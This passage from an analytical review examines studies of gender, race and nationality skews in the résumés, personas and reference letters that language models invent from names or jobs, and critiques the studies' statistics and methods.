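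Cohere's Command R+ showed the opposite pattern, making 90% of people upper-class when the prompt stated that they were White and 82% when it left race unspecified. A general tendency of language models to invent grand careers would not produce such different results across models. The default seems to depend on the model and the prompt, and asking for a Google vice-president invites prestigious details far more than giving a first name does.

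The differences between women and men were more consistent, though not always a matter of status. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the person an engineer 95.2% of the time when given a man's name and 22.2% of the time when given a woman's name. It made women teachers (24.4%) and executives (21.4%) about as often as engineers. When the prompt stated the person's gender instead of giving a name, the gap shrank, with 100% of men and 80% of women as engineers. Associating men with engineering fits a common stereotype, but a study that scored these occupations only by prestige could miss the skew or even find that it favoured women, because an executive usually ranks above an engineer.

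### Whether newer models do better

*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) is the largest recent audit to record both education and occupation. The researchers asked 12 models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to brainstorm "diverse user profiles", 20 at a time, until they had 10,000 from each model. Every profile gave a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They then measured how strongly each identity attribute was linked to social class, education, occupation and main interest, using a version of Cramér's V rescaled so that a score above 1 means a very strong link.

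The average score over all 16 pairs of attributes fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.95 for GPT-5, so newer models were not reliably less biased by this measure. The link between gender and education changed little, at 0.44 in GPT-3.5, 0.38 in GPT-4o and 0.40 in GPT-5. Gender had a much stronger link to occupation, at 1.07 in GPT-5. These models therefore varied the kind of work more than the level of education between women and men, much as Claude did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

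Like a name-swap test, this audit cannot detect prestige skew. Its scores alone also cannot show whether a difference matches a stereotype, because a model that gave women more doctorates than men would score the same as one that did the reverse. Names had the highest scores, but if most names appear only a few times in 10,000 profiles, chance alone will produce a sizeable link between names and education.

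Other audits compare generated workers with real ones but record mainly gender or race. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), for example, compares the gender and race of imaginary people in 41 occupations with American labour statistics. The direction of the gender skew varies between studies. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), a model that had only been pretrained and had to choose each worker's gender overstated the share of women, relative to labour statistics, in nearly all of 84 occupations. GPT-4 underrepresented women in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025). Asked to write biographies for a mix of occupations taken from the census for England and Wales, it produced 200 men and 102 women, although women make up nearly half the workforce there.

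Signs of privilege can also appear without any named university. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) used a classifier trained on real university applications to guess applicants' backgrounds from essays written by language models. Depending on the model, it judged that between 74% and 90% of the essays came from applicants whose parents had attended college, compared with about half of the real applicants. Yet the essays from three of the four models mostly resembled those of applicants with below-average grades. The classifier may be responding to polished prose rather than to anything the essays state about a family, so this is only indirect evidence about invented facts.

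All these models generated the person's attributes themselves. When the chip maker NVIDIA built a dataset of one million imaginary Koreans, it used a statistical model based partly on official population data to assign each person's sex, age, region, education and occupation, and a language model then wrote the descriptions. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared the dataset with South Korea's population register. For any group defined by sex, age and province, the share in the dataset was within 1.81 percentage points of the real one. They did not check education, occupation or the written descriptions. The descriptions can still contain invented details. If a record shows only that someone has a degree, for example, the language model can add that it came from the country's most famous university.

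## Résumés written from nothing but a name or a job

A model asked to write a résumé from just a name or a job has to invent most of a career, because employers expect a degree, job titles and dates. Researchers can test how much of that career depends on the name by changing only the name in the request. Social scientists ran such name-swap tests on employers long before anyone tried them on language models.

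*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces hiring audits back to the mid-twentieth century, when researchers sent actors to apply for jobs in person. Later researchers posted written applications instead, which can be identical except for the name. In the best-known of these experiments, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Applicants with typically White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a smaller gap of 1.6 points from about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies.

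In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this design with 14 language models in place of the employers. They gave each model a real advertisement for an entry-level job and a candidate's profile, and asked whether to offer the candidate a phone interview, yes or no. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, selected candidates with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, ten favoured women and two showed no gap. The researchers suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this.

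### Why writing a résumé reveals more than scoring one

A model that writes a résumé has to invent the degree, jobs and dates, and its defaults can affect each of them. When a model scores a finished résumé, those details are already there, so the name can only shift the score.

Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate résumés and write them, using the same 32 names for both tasks. On a scale from 1 to 100, it rated résumés with White names 0.8 to 1.1 points higher than those with names from other groups. That gap is small, since ratings of the same résumé typically varied by about 5 points between attempts. The racial gap was no longer significant when they asked how likely the model was to interview or hire the person. When GPT-3.5 wrote the résumés, the names affected years of experience, languages and the country where the person had studied.

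Part of this contrast may be chance, because a résumé has many features to compare and a few will differ by luck. But the contrast does mean that a model can score people almost evenly and still invent different careers for them. So the reversal that Gao and colleagues found in scoring doesn't show that newer models have stopped inventing stereotyped careers or started inventing the opposite kind.

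A model may refuse to answer a direct question about a stereotype. Koh, Plata and Chai (2023), in *BAD*, told models that someone was, for example, an Asian man, and asked whether he was probably a software engineer, a speech-language pathologist or a retail supervisor. GPT-4 often refused to choose. A request for a résumé does not look like a question about stereotypes, so a model is less likely to refuse it.

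### Software engineers and marketers

For their main experiment, Koh and colleagues had the free version of ChatGPT write 240 résumés, each in a new chat. The prompt gave a full name but no job, and asked for real cities and universities instead of placeholders such as "XYZ University". The names covered two genders and four ethnic groups, with 30 résumés for each combination and five for each name.

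| Field | Group | Share of the group's résumés | Share of all other résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Male names | 54% | 20% |
| Software engineering | Asian and Pacific Islander names | 67% | 27% |
| Marketing | Female names | 63% | 34% |
| Marketing | White names | 72% | 41% |

Koh and colleagues tested only the ethnic differences for statistical significance, but a gap of 34 points between 120 men and 120 women is much larger than chance would usually produce. The percentages imply that about 37% of the résumés were for software engineers and 49% for people in marketing. ChatGPT thus had two main defaults, and the name affected but did not determine which one it used. One résumé for Bradley Becker described a software engineer in San Francisco with a degree from UCLA, and another described a marketing manager in Seattle who had studied at the University of Washington.

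Koh and colleagues compared these results with the American workforce by calculating how much more likely each group was than the average worker to be in a given field. Asian and Pacific Islander men are more than eight times as likely as the average worker to be software engineers, but were only 2.2 times as likely in ChatGPT's résumés. Most other groups were also closer to the average in the résumés than in the workforce. White women were an exception, because none of their 30 résumés was for a software engineer.

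This does not show that ChatGPT corrected a real imbalance. If 37% of all résumés are for software engineers, no group can exceed the average by a factor of more than 100/37, or about 2.7, even if all of its résumés are for software engineers. The observed factor of 2.2 is not far below that limit. In the real workforce, where software engineers are a small minority, a factor of eight is possible. Koh and colleagues make the same point and still count the results as biased.

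### Experience, languages and foreign degrees

Armstrong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for ten résumés for each of their 32 names, or 320 in all. They told the model that the person was applying for a position in the United States and asked it to include education, skills and up to three jobs with exact dates. They then read every résumé and recorded its details by hand.

They report that women had about 16 months less work experience than men, but in their statistical model that figure applies only to White names. In the model, the gap is smaller for Black and Hispanic names, and women with Asian names have slightly more experience than men.

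| Names | Men's experience (months) | Women's experience (months) | Women's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66 | 50 | −16 |
| Black | 59 | 54 | −5 |
| Hispanic | 57 | 53 | −4 |
| Asian | 48 | 50 | +2 |

Averaged over the four groups, women had about six months less experience than men. The sample is too small to establish that the gap differs between groups, but it gives little support for a general 16-month gap between women and men. White men stand out more clearly than women do, with at least seven months more experience than any other group.

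The type of work also followed stereotypes. Most jobs in computing and engineering went to men, especially those with Asian names, and most jobs in administration, business and retail went to women. GPT-3.5 gave no one with a Black name an engineering job, though only 23 of the roughly 950 jobs were in engineering.

Armstrong and colleagues also looked for career breaks that might suggest maternity leave. Gaps of about nine months were common, but women's résumés had no more of them than men's. Nearly all the gaps fell between internships, and nine months is about the length of an American academic year, so the résumés seem to follow the pattern of a student who works every summer.

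The clearest differences concerned nationality. Spanish appeared on 65% of the résumés for Hispanic names, and 45% of those for Asian names listed language skills, usually in an Asian language. Résumés for White and Black names seldom listed any languages. Fifteen of the 80 résumés for Asian names included study and work in Asia, and three of the 80 for Hispanic names included both in Mexico. None of the résumés for White or Black names included study or work abroad. One résumé for a Hispanic woman stated that she held a green card, which would make her a permanent resident but not a citizen.

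Many signs of immigration appeared even though Armstrong and colleagues had chosen names that people were unlikely to associate with immigrants. Listing Spanish is not necessarily an error, since many Hispanic Americans speak it, and the researchers did not compare the 65% with a real rate. The foreign degrees are more likely to be wrong, because many people with Asian names were born and educated in the United States.

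### Younger women and older men

Résumés a model writes for women could show less experience than those it writes for men just because it gives women different jobs. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, ruled this out by including the job in the prompt. They used the same 32 names as Armstrong and colleagues and had GPT-4o mini write 20 résumés for each name in each of 54 occupations, 34,560 in all. Every résumé had to include a date of birth, a graduation date and the number of years of relevant experience.

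Within the same occupation, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men on average. They had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience.

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran two control conditions. In the first, they gave the model each occupation 50 times without a name or gender. The women in the main experiment were younger and less experienced than the applicants it invented in this condition, and the men were older and more experienced, so both female and male names moved the model away from its default for the job. In the second, they again gave only the occupation but asked the model to include the applicant's gender. The men it invented were still 1.3 years older than the women, so the age gap did not depend on the particular names.

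Whether the gap is an error depends on the real ages of people in these jobs. Guilbeault and colleagues call it a distortion because American census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Their more detailed census comparison used pictures from Google Images, not the résumés. There were no census figures for age by both gender and occupation, so they matched 867 occupations to the census and grouped them into five broad industries. In production and services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but they looked younger than men in the images.

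No equivalent comparison exists for the résumés. The 54 occupations include fashion model, astronaut and clarinettist, so they are not a cross-section of the workforce. In a profession that few women entered until recently, women may well be younger than men. The experiment is strong evidence that the model treats female and male names differently, but weaker evidence that it exaggerates a real difference.

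In the second phase, GPT-4o mini scored the résumés it had written on a scale of 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. In Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, Guilbeault compares this pattern with organisations that hire young women to become more diverse but do not promote them. The advantage for young women fits the results of Gao and colleagues, who used entry-level jobs and found that most later models favoured women.

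The effects on the scores were small. For the same occupation and name, each additional year of age added about 0.04 points, so being 1.6 years younger would lower a woman's score by less than a tenth of a point. Each year added 0.04 points more for men than for women, a difference of 0.8 points over 20 years. Each résumé also had its own invented contents, so the scoring phase was not a name-swap test. Older applicants generally had more experience, which a recruiter might reasonably reward, and older men's résumés may have been stronger in other ways.

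### A degree for everyone

All 240 résumés that Koh and colleagues collected included at least a bachelor's degree. All 320 in Armstrong's study had a bachelor's degree and none higher. Fewer than half of American adults have a bachelor's degree, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2025). RBR's *New Educational Attainment Data Comes From Census* gives the share for employed workers from the same release, and The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Three in Ten Black Americans Over Age 25 Hold a Bachelor’s Degree* gives the shares by race.

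| Group | Bachelor's degree or higher |
|---|---|
| People in both sets of résumés | 100% |
| Employed Americans | 44.5% |
| Americans aged 25 to 39 | 42.8% |
| Women aged 25 and over | 40.1% |
| Men aged 25 and over | 37.1% |
| White Americans over 25 | 38.6% |
| Black Americans over 25 | 29.6% |

The models gave everyone a degree but gave different groups different jobs. A name-swap test would miss this prestige skew in education. The skew also inflates the educational record of Black people as a group more than that of White people, because a smaller share of Black Americans have degrees.

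The same default can lower a person's standing. Community College Daily's *DataPoints* (2025) reports that 14.9% of American adults have a master's degree or higher. At that rate, about 48 of Armstrong's 320 résumés would have listed a degree at that level. A model that gives everyone a bachelor's degree understates the education of about one in seven adults, though it exaggerates that of most.

The comparison with all adults probably overstates the skew, because people who need a formal résumé are likely to be better educated than average. The prompts also encouraged degrees, since Koh and colleagues asked for real universities and Armstrong and colleagues asked for an education section. Even so, real people who send out résumés probably don't all have degrees.

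Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the model learned from sample résumés, which are often posted online to help students find their first job. Their other results fit this explanation. About 94% of the résumés included an internship, 72% of the graduation dates were 2018 or later, and no résumé listed a job in manufacturing, transport, health care or food service. If sample résumés are the cause, the degree on every résumé comes from the kind of document the researchers requested. A biography would draw on different examples and might have a different default.

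Neither study measured whether the universities were prestigious. Koh and colleagues recorded where each imaginary person had studied but analysed only the jobs. Their dataset is public, so another researcher could count how many of the 240 people went to elite universities.

### Small name lists

Koh and colleagues used 48 names, while Armstrong's and Guilbeault's teams used the same 32. With so few names, one name can strongly affect its group's results. Kenji Yoshida is the only Japanese name among Armstrong's eight Asian ones, and GPT-3.5 wrote ten résumés for it. Japanese appeared as a language on 11 of the 80 Asian résumés, so that name probably accounts for most of them. If the list had included three Japanese names, more of the Asian résumés would have listed Japanese.

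Wang and colleagues asked four models for profiles from a name alone. GPT-4o mini made 80% of the people with White names Jewish, a significantly different share from the one it produced when the prompt stated that the person was White. The particular names the researchers chose are a more likely explanation than a general tendency to describe White Americans as Jewish.

Writing more résumés for the same names does not solve this problem, because it only measures the model's response to those names more precisely. Armstrong and colleagues allowed for differences between individual names in their analysis, which is one reason their estimates are uncertain. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a résumé-screening experiment, used 320 first names, with 40 for each combination of race and gender. Guilbeault and colleagues avoided the problem for gender by also letting the model choose the applicant, but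 they had no similar check for race.

### Results from newer experiments

The models in all three studies are old. Koh's résumés date from 2023, Armstrong and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 from that year, and the third study used GPT-4o mini, which came out in 2024. No one appears to have published an exact repeat with the leading models of 2026.

In the closest recent experiment, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had small models write résumés in German. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3. Thirty real job seekers had answered a questionnaire about their skills and preferences, and the researchers combined each person's answers with 40 names, half of them female and half Turkish. The answers included no employers, universities or dates, and the prompt told the models to make realistic assumptions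 about missing details. Every applicant was 40 years old, so the age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found could not appear.

The résumés for women and men did not differ notably in length or show a consistent difference in the use of assertive or caring words. But a simple classifier could still often identify the gender of the name from the wording. Leininger and colleagues removed the names and neutralised gendered word endings, then trained the classifier on the remaining text. It was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o mini and 87.7% for Gemini, compared with 50% for random guessing.

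The strongest clue was the word for "specialist". The models tended to use the neutral *Fachkraft* for women. For men, GPT-4o mini more often used *Fachmann* and Gemini used *Profi*. This difference in style doesn't change anyone's qualifications. One size of Qwen came closer to a stereotype, mentioning sport and a focus on results more often for men.

The classifier could barely distinguish Turkish names from German ones, with an accuracy of 50% for GPT-4o mini and 52% for Gemini. This seems to contradict the signs of immigration in Armstrong's résumés, but the two results may be compatible. The German experiment gave the models a detailed profile, which left less to invent. The classifier also ignored any word that appeared in fewer than ten of a model's 1,200 résumés, so it could have missed an occasional degree from Ankara or Izmir. Leininger and colleagues do not report comparing the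 invented degrees, employers or years of experience.

Job stereotypes persist in newer models. In their audit of imaginary user profiles, Cao and colleagues added up the differences between the percentages of women and men in each occupation. The total would be 0 if both sexes had the same mix of jobs and 200 if they had no jobs in common. It ranged from 54 for GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano to 90 for Mistral-medium, and GPT-5 mini was much less balanced than GPT-5 nano. In Koh's résumés from 2023, the differences for software engineering and marketing alone add up to 63. The prompts differed too much for an exact comparison, but these figures show no sign of steady improvement.

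Models also make strong assumptions when they are given a job and have to invent the person who holds it. *Generating the Modal Worker* collected 1.5 million descriptions of invented workers from four models and found that the models made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic and, in many occupations, almost never included Black workers. They tended to describe nearly every worker in a job as the kind most common in that job.

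### What a name-only request shows about real people

Two of the three main studies made it hard for a model to leave details out. Koh and colleagues told ChatGPT not to use placeholders, and Guilbeault and colleagues required a date of birth. Armstrong and colleagues did neither. When they wrote "Anonymous" or "Anonymized" in place of a name, most of the résumés had no dates and contained blanks to fill in, but when they gave a name, GPT-3.5 supplied the details. The experiments therefore show which details a model tends to invent, but not how often it would invent them about someone real.

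Résumés written from only a name or a job are most relevant to people who ask a chatbot to draft a résumé and give it too little information. If Helen Marsh asked for a résumé and gave only her name, she would probably notice a false degree, but a recruiter who asked for a summary of her career might not.

The size of the skew would depend on which fact was missing. The largest gender differences were in the choice of occupation, which a user has already settled by saying that Marsh is a drainage engineer. The remaining skew is closer to that in the experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, where women were given about a year less experience than men. That gap hardly matters for one woman, because a guess at her age from her name and job could easily be wrong by a decade, but across thousands it would consistently make women look slightly more junior than men.

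Invented signs of nationality can matter much more to an individual. If a model gives a degree from a Japanese university to a Kenji Yoshida who grew up and studied in Ohio, an employer might wrongly conclude that he needs a visa.

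## Reference letters that add praise the facts do not contain

A reference letter needs praise as well as facts. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft one may supply the candidate's job and qualifications, but the model usually has to come up with the praise. Most research on these letters has looked at whether models praise women and men in stereotyped ways.

This research borrows the distinction between agentic and communal language from studies of letters written by people. Agentic language describes someone who leads, achieves and takes the initiative, while communal language describes someone who is warm, helpful and good with others. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, summarise reviews of letters in academic medicine, which often found more agentic language for men and more communal language for women. Letters for women were also more likely to mention their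 personal lives or to offer faint praise such as "She can do the job". But Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, cite a systematic review of letters for orthopaedic surgeons that found no significant bias against women.

The wording of a reference letter can affect a career. *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* points out that employers may read letters before they decide whom to interview. Readers tend to consider people more hirable when a letter describes them in agentic terms, according to research cited in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023). Readers may not realise that a model wrote the letter. In a Stanford study reported by PsyPost (2023), ChatGPT's letters for four imaginary academics were nearly indistinguishable from letters written by people.

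### Kelly and Joseph

Wan and colleagues first had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 at the time) write 120 reference letters from almost no information. Each prompt gave a name and gender (Kelly, female, or Joseph, male), one of five ages and one of 12 occupations, such as student, chef or comedian. In one pair of letters about students, Kelly was a "well-liked member" of her academic community and Joseph was a "natural leader".

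To compare the letters, they counted words from nine lists and calculated an odds ratio for each list. For agentic words, this is the number of agentic words per other word in Joseph's letters, divided by the same figure for Kelly's. The ratio was 1.18, as it would be if Joseph's letters had 59 agentic words for every 10,000 others and Kelly's had 50. It was 1.07 for leadership words, 0.91 for communal words and 0.84 for words about personal life. Professional words, such as "career" and "office", were equally common in both sets of letters.

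These differences fit the stereotype, but the evidence is weak. Wan and colleagues call this part of their study preliminary and give no significance tests for it. The word lists are crude (the feminine one includes "commit" and "trust"), and the comparison uses only two names, Kelly and Joseph, so the differences may not hold for women and men in general.

### Letters written from a biography

In the main experiment, Wan and colleagues gave the models facts to use in the letters. They took Wikipedia biographies, mostly of comedians, writers and actors, and changed the names and pronouns to produce 3,014 biographies of women and 3,014 of men. ChatGPT wrote a letter for each of the 6,028. Alpaca, a small open model, produced 4,228 usable letters, and the rest of its outputs were blank, repetitive or not letters.

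Changing the names did not always hide who the people were. ChatGPT's letter for "Kiril Renner" praises her work in *Possession* and *Queen Margot*, both films starring Isabelle Adjani. Alpaca recommended a man called Christoph Walters for his role as "Shug Walters" in *The Color Purple*. The character is a woman named Shug Avery, and her surname was probably changed because she shares it with Margaret Avery, who played her. If a model linked the career to the real actress, its letter could have drawn on information about her from its training data.

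Wan and colleagues used three classifiers to label each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. They compared the average shares of formal, positive and agentic sentences in men's and women's letters. The table gives the *t* statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its uncertainty. A value above zero means men's letters scored higher.

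| | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.48 | 3.04 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 1.47 |
| Agency | 10.47 | 8.42 |

They report bias on all three measures in both models, but they used a lenient 10% significance threshold. At the usual 5%, ChatGPT's difference in formality and Alpaca's in positivity would not be significant.

The agency result is far too strong to be chance, but with thousands of letters, even a small difference can be highly statistically significant. ChatGPT's *t* of 10.47 implies a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's letter would be more agentic than a randomly chosen woman's about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

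The agency classifier was also less reliable than it first appeared. Wan and colleagues trained it on biographies that ChatGPT had rewritten in agentic and communal styles, and measured its accuracy at about 90%. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) later tested it on new sentences with human-checked labels, and it was right only 66% of the time. They trained a new classifier that reached 92% and applied it to the letters from the biography experiment. The share of agentic sentences was still about 2.3 percentage points higher in men's letters than in women's, or about half a sentence in a 20-sentence letter.

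### Sentences the biography does not support

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the bias was worse in the material the models added. They define this "hallucination bias" as the harmful propagation or amplification of bias in hallucinated content. To find that content, they used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text logically supports another. They checked each sentence of a letter against the whole biography and flagged those it did not support. They then compared the flagged sentences with the full letter, separately for women and men.

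They counted bias as amplified if the flagged sentences were significantly more formal, positive or agentic than the full letter when the letter was for a man, or significantly less so when it was for a woman. By these criteria, ChatGPT's additions were more formal and more positive for men, and less agentic for women.

This does not show that ChatGPT treated women and men differently. The men's tests checked only for an increase and the women's only for a decrease. In one-sided tests like these, the p-value is close to 0 when the scores clearly move in the tested direction and close to 1 when they clearly move the other way. Whenever the p-value for one sex was close to 0, the p-value for the other was 0.99 or 1.00, so the flagged sentences differed from the full letter in the same direction for both sexes.

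| Flagged sentences compared with the full letter | Women | Men | Reported as bias for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, formality | Higher | Higher | Men |
| ChatGPT, positivity | Higher | Higher | Men |
| ChatGPT, agency | Lower | Lower | Women |
| Alpaca, formality | Lower | Lower | Women |
| Alpaca, positivity | Higher | Higher | Men |
| Alpaca, agency | Lower | Lower | Women |

A simpler explanation is that the entailment model separated sentences about films and awards, which mostly come from the biography, from sentences about character, which mostly do not. If praise of someone's character is typically less agentic than a list of achievements, the flagged sentences will be less agentic whoever the letter is about. To find a gender bias in the additions, Wan and colleagues needed to test whether agency fell further for women than for men, and they did not report such a test. Their definition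 also makes it hard for a model to pass, because it counts flagged sentences as propagating bias even when they are no different from the full letter.

The additions may still differ between women and men. In the examples Wan and colleagues selected, a female comedian's "infectious personality" makes her "a joy to work with", while a man with the same biography has "natural comedic talent" and "professionalism". But no biography could entail that someone is a joy to work with, and a human referee would add similar opinions. Much of what the test flags is therefore ordinary praise rather than false claims about someone's record. The result mainly concerns tone and provides little evidence about invented degrees, jobs or awards.

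### More names and more prompts

Kaplan and colleagues ran a broader test in mid-2023, also with GPT-3.5, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used the 100 most popular male names and the 100 most popular female names in the United States over the past century. For each name, they requested letters for a research position, an early career award and a "kind colleague" award, and repeated this with longer versions of the three prompts. They measured what share of each letter's words belonged to categories such as agentic and communal.

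On four of the six prompts, letters for women contained more communal wording or more of the words that guides to reference writing advise against. The difference in agentic language was much less consistent. Women's letters had less of it than men's for the two short award prompts and more for the two longer ones, with no significant difference for the research position. One of the longer prompts asked for a letter for a "hardworking and compassionate colleague of the year award", which seems unlikely to make a model describe women as leaders. Kaplan and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

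They also generated 100 letters each for James and Mary, using the short prompt for the early career award. Mary's letters were more agentic than James's, the opposite of the result for the full set of 200 names on the same prompt. A comparison of Kelly and Joseph may be just as unrepresentative.

Two smaller studies from 2024 disagree. Desai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Perpetuates Bias*, asked ChatGPT for letters supporting a surgeon's promotion. The letters for women referred more to compassion and empathy, and those for men more to skill and reputation, but the study compared only three letters for each sex. *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024) found no significant gender gap in ChatGPT's letters for applicants for ear, nose and throat surgery training. Male-associated words made up 39% of the gendered wording for women and 38% for men.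 The applicant's school, research and other activities significantly affected the wording. A model may therefore praise graduates of different universities differently, though a count of male-associated words does not show whether it favours graduates of famous ones.

Wan and Chang extended the research to race. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral write letters from prompts that gave a name, age, race, gender and occupation but no biography. Letters for White people tended to be the most agentic, and letters for Black people tended to be the least agentic. In all three models, agency varied less among the four racial groups than between women and men.

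The gender gap was also about twice as large in these letters. The share of agentic sentences was roughly 5 percentage points higher in men's letters than in women's, compared with 2.3 points in the letters based on biographies. Models wrote both sets, so the comparison provides no evidence about people. Wan and Chang, who had no human-written letters, used the earlier letters as a substitute and present the larger gap as a sign that language models are more biased than people. The difference instead fits the explanation that a model relies less on stereotypes when it has facts about the person, though other differences between the experiments, including the models, could also have contributed.

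### Letters from GPT-5

The most recent audit with detailed results found little or no gender gap. In October 2025, Mao and colleagues gave 30 pairs of prompts to GPT-5. Each prompt described a medical student applying to train as an orthopaedic surgeon and the student's relationship with the referee. The prompts in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, Hannah or Eric, and pronouns. Mao and colleagues then repeated the test with every applicant named Alex, changing only the pronouns.

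| Share of words in the letter | Hannah | Eric | Alex (she) | Alex (he) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 2.11% | 2.15% | 2.18% | 2.10% |
| Communal | 0.86% | 0.88% | 0.94% | 0.92% |
| Personal pronouns | 10.5% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Prosocial (such as "loyal" and "dependable") | 2.81% | 2.83% | 3.27% | 2.79% |

None of the differences in agentic or communal words was significant, but Hannah's letters contained significantly more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication than Eric's. All three differences disappeared in the second test. There, letters for the female Alex had more prosocial words, a category in which Hannah's and Eric's letters had been almost identical.

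Mao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's letters contain systematic differences between women and men, but their results only weakly support this. They made 30 comparisons in each test, not counting two that confirmed the use of male and female words. At the 5% level, chance would produce about three significant results across both tests, and they found four. They describe no correction for the number of comparisons, and the strict Bonferroni method would leave none of the four significant. The same thing has happened in name-swap tests of other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons survived correction.

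The GPT-5 result does not rule out a small gap. With 30 pairs, the test could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, roughly twice the agency gap that Wan and colleagues found in 2023. The test also used detailed prompts, so it doesn't show what GPT-5 would write from a name alone. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and no comparable audit of letters from the leading models of late 2026 appears to exist.

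### Attempts to remove the gap

Telling a model to be fair can make it more biased. Wan and Chang repeated their experiment with a sentence at the end of each prompt that told the model to show no bias in language agency across gender or race. The table shows the variance in agency between groups in the letters, where 0 would mean that every group had the same average.

| | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
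|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 51.4 |
| Mistral | 59.1 | 69.9 | 7.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 20.3 |

In GPT-3.5, the instruction nearly eliminated the difference between women and men but greatly increased the differences between racial groups. Only Llama 3 improved on both. Wan and Chang suggest that the models may not have learned what fairness means for this kind of language. They tried only one wording, and newer models may follow such an instruction better.

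Another approach is to edit finished letters to remove words that hint at the applicant's gender. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tried this on 8,992 real letters for doctors applying to train in anaesthesiology. They replaced names with placeholders and male words with female ones, then trained language models to identify the applicant's gender from what was left. The best accuracy was 68%, slightly lower than always answering "male" would have achieved, because 69% of the letters were for men. Alexander and colleagues therefore gave more weight to a score that treats both sexes equally, and concluded that the models still did better than chance. Removing the most revealing words, which included "emotional" and "humanitarian" for women, lowered accuracy by at most 5.5%.

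### Achievements nobody has counted

None of these experiments counted invented awards, ranks or roles. They measured sentence style or word frequency, so a false prize might register only as another word about achievement. They therefore provide almost no evidence about prestige skew. The biography experiment would have been a poor test of it anyway, because the model was prompted to write as a "prestigious" member of the person's profession.

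The published examples contain invented achievements. ChatGPT wrote that Joseph belonged to engineering clubs, although the prompt said only that he was a 22-year-old student at UCLA. Kaplan and colleagues quote a letter that credits a man called Nicholas with "groundbreaking discoveries", when the prompt gave only his name and asked for a recommendation for an early career award. Their excerpt for Abigail, from the same prompt, praises her integrity, humility and willingness to help others. This pair suggests that a stereotype could affect which achievements a model invents, as well as the letter's tone, but the researchers chose the excerpts to illustrate a contrast. They have published all 1,400 letters, so someone could count the invented achievements for women and men.

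Letters can also contain invented details about the referee. In one letter for Joseph, ChatGPT wrote that the referee had worked with him for more than 15 years. If Helen Marsh's manager asked a model to draft a reference and supplied only her job title, the draft might make a similar claim, which the manager would easily notice. The manager would be less likely to question a sentence that called Marsh warm and supportive, even if she was better known for taking charge when a storm drain failed.

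## How to measure the skew for real people

To measure the skew directly, researchers could run a large test that compares the degrees and jobs a model invents for real people with their actual ones. Other audits have developed most of the methods this would need. The main difficulties are finding people obscure enough that the model has to guess, and deciding what an unbiased guess would look like.

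### Choosing the people

Doctors are a good group to start with. The *Doctors and Clinicians Data Dictionary* from CMS, the American agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, describes the agency's public file of clinicians. The 2019 edition gives each clinician's name, gender, medical school, graduation year, specialty and practice address. Most of these clinicians are not famous. Clinicians with several practice addresses appear on several lines, so the researcher must first merge the lines by identification number. The file has no field for race, but AHRQ, another American health agency, has a codebook for a physician directory that lists both race and medical school. A researcher who could match that directory to names would not need to guess anyone's race.

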